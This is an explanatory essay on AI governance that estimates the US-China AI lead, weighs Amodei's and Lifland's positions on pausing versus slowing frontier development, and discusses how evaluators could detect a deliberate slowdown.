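The newsletter ChinaTalk has published an estimate of how a slowdown by American companies would affect Chinese AI. Its analyst thinks China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work.

The first figure rests mainly on the average gap of about seven months found by Epoch, a group that tracks AI progress. The second comes from a calculation by the think tank IFP. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, and in the past an advantage of that size has meant a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

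Several assumptions could fail:

- Epoch compares dates of public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. The analyst would add about two months to the gap for this reason.
- The evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce. Followers also gain in other ways, such as by buying last year's training data cheaply or stealing secrets, so 6.5 months may be too low.
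- Computing power has to go on mattering as much as it has. The analyst sees little reason to think that Chinese companies use theirs more efficiently.
- American companies are trying to block distillation. Anthropic reports early signs that it has cut the data taken by 90 to 99 per cent, but expects people to find ways round its defences.

These figures can be used to estimate how much a limit on computing power might shrink the American lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, their lead before any following would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If following always removes 6.5 months, 3.25 months would remain, and if it always halves the lead, about 4.9 would remain. If the companies gave up three-quarters of their computing power, the first assumption would leave no lead and the second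 would leave about 3.25 months. The analyst's conclusion that such limits would shrink the American lead but probably not end it is therefore safer for moderate limits than for severe ones.

Holding finished models back from release may hardly change the gap between American and Chinese companies. If Chinese companies gain six months by following, and American companies keep each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies have nothing new to follow in that time. But this is not pacing, because it would not slow development inside American companies.

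A seven-month lead is shorter than the delay Amodei wants. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If American companies took an extra year and Chinese companies did not slow down, China would reach those capabilities five months before the United States. With a 13-month lead, the Americans could take an extra year and still be first by one month, but an extra two years would put them 11 months behind. China would not immediately fall back to a 13-month lag if it lost access to American models, because its companies would keep what they had already learned.

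If the United States slowed down alone, it could therefore gain months, and perhaps a year if China depends heavily on American work. Mowshowitz replies that the United States can also slow China directly, and he supports three bills for that purpose. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. The hotline is a first step in communication, but reporting an accident does not commit either country to slowing down.

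### A pause and a slower pace

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", yet he wants everyone to slow down. His appeal is consistent because it treats the outcome as coming but assumes people can change when it arrives and how much harm it does. It is less clear whether his reasons support the appeal.

He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely. All three are reasons to think a pause is undesirable, but none shows that it is infeasible. The first also applies only to a pause that leaves out authoritarian states, since China would not get ahead if it verifiably stopped at the same time.

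Perhaps he means that China would never agree, or that nobody could verify a stop. But an agreed speed limit faces the same obstacles, and might be harder to verify. During a total halt, training any new frontier model would be a violation. Under a speed limit, inspectors would have to judge whether a company was training its model too fast. However, a company or country that slows down only a little gives up less, so it has less reason to cheat, and one that is ahead can delay slightly without losing its lead. That makes modest pacing more feasible than a long pause, though also less useful.

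One company can pause briefly, as OpenAI reports having done. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, but the other companies could carry on.

Lifland would reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would use up some of the American lead. If the lead is seven months and a three-month pause used up three of them, the companies would resume with a four-month lead. Whether the pause is worth that loss depends on how much it would improve the chance of a deal, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

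Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how long safety work will take. A modest slowdown could be worthwhile if Amodei is right that another year or two would achieve a great deal, but it would leave most of the danger in place if Lifland is right that the work takes many years.

### What would show that people changed the pace

Even on optimistic assumptions, the measures announced so far would delay AI only slightly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the proposed waits. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can continue to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion, a 90-day wait would add about 189 days. These results depend on the model's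 assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. They also leave out Amodei's proposal to block models that cross a threshold without better safeguards, which could cause a much longer delay or none.

Anthropic's six-week delay will be hard to detect from outside. METR estimates that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year brings 104 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate. If the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it does not, the year would still bring 92 weeks' worth, or 1.77 times the old rate. According to the Tech Trenches blogger, METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3, so METR could not distinguish 1.77 from 2.

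Release dates are not much better evidence of a deliberate slowdown. Suppose the gaps between a company's major models vary by chance, with a standard deviation of six weeks. Even with no deliberate delay, a gap at least six weeks longer than average would occur about 16 per cent of the time. Four gaps would average at least six weeks too long only about 2 per cent of the time. Release dates could therefore reveal a sustained slowdown, but not a single postponed training run.

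A longer gap would still not show why companies slowed down. They may have run short of chips or money, or found the next improvement difficult. The best evidence of a deliberate change would be a plan given to evaluators beforehand, stating when training would start and how much computing power it would use, together with a record of what the company gave up. If the company then had the chips and staff ready and still waited, a shortage could not explain the delay.

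A legal wait would be a cleaner test because it would begin on a known date. Evaluators could record when each new model was first used for capability research, and compare progress before and after the law took effect. The blogger reports METR's estimate that around 80 per cent of Anthropic's speed-up probably comes from its own use of AI. If that is right, even a rule that removed AI's whole contribution would slow the company from 2 times last year's speed to about 1.2 times. A wait that only forced researchers to use a slightly older model should have a much smaller effect. If progress slowed by more than that, something else would probably be contributing.

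All of this needs a common measure of progress, and OpenAI has begun to publish one called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations to set thresholds, and to make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Companies would have to test their models on the same text in the same way, and perplexity would miss abilities that a model gains from later training. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman calls the whole proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

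How rivals behave would be more informative than any one company's figures. If Anthropic waits until January and the others use the time to overtake it, the delay will have changed who leads rather than how fast the frontier moves. If another company postpones a training run it was ready to start, and lets evaluators confirm this, the case for deliberate pacing will be much stronger. A simpler check in January will be whether Anthropic waits longer if its safety work is not yet good enough, as Amodei has said it will. Evaluators could hold the company to this only if it had defined "good enough" in writing beforehand.
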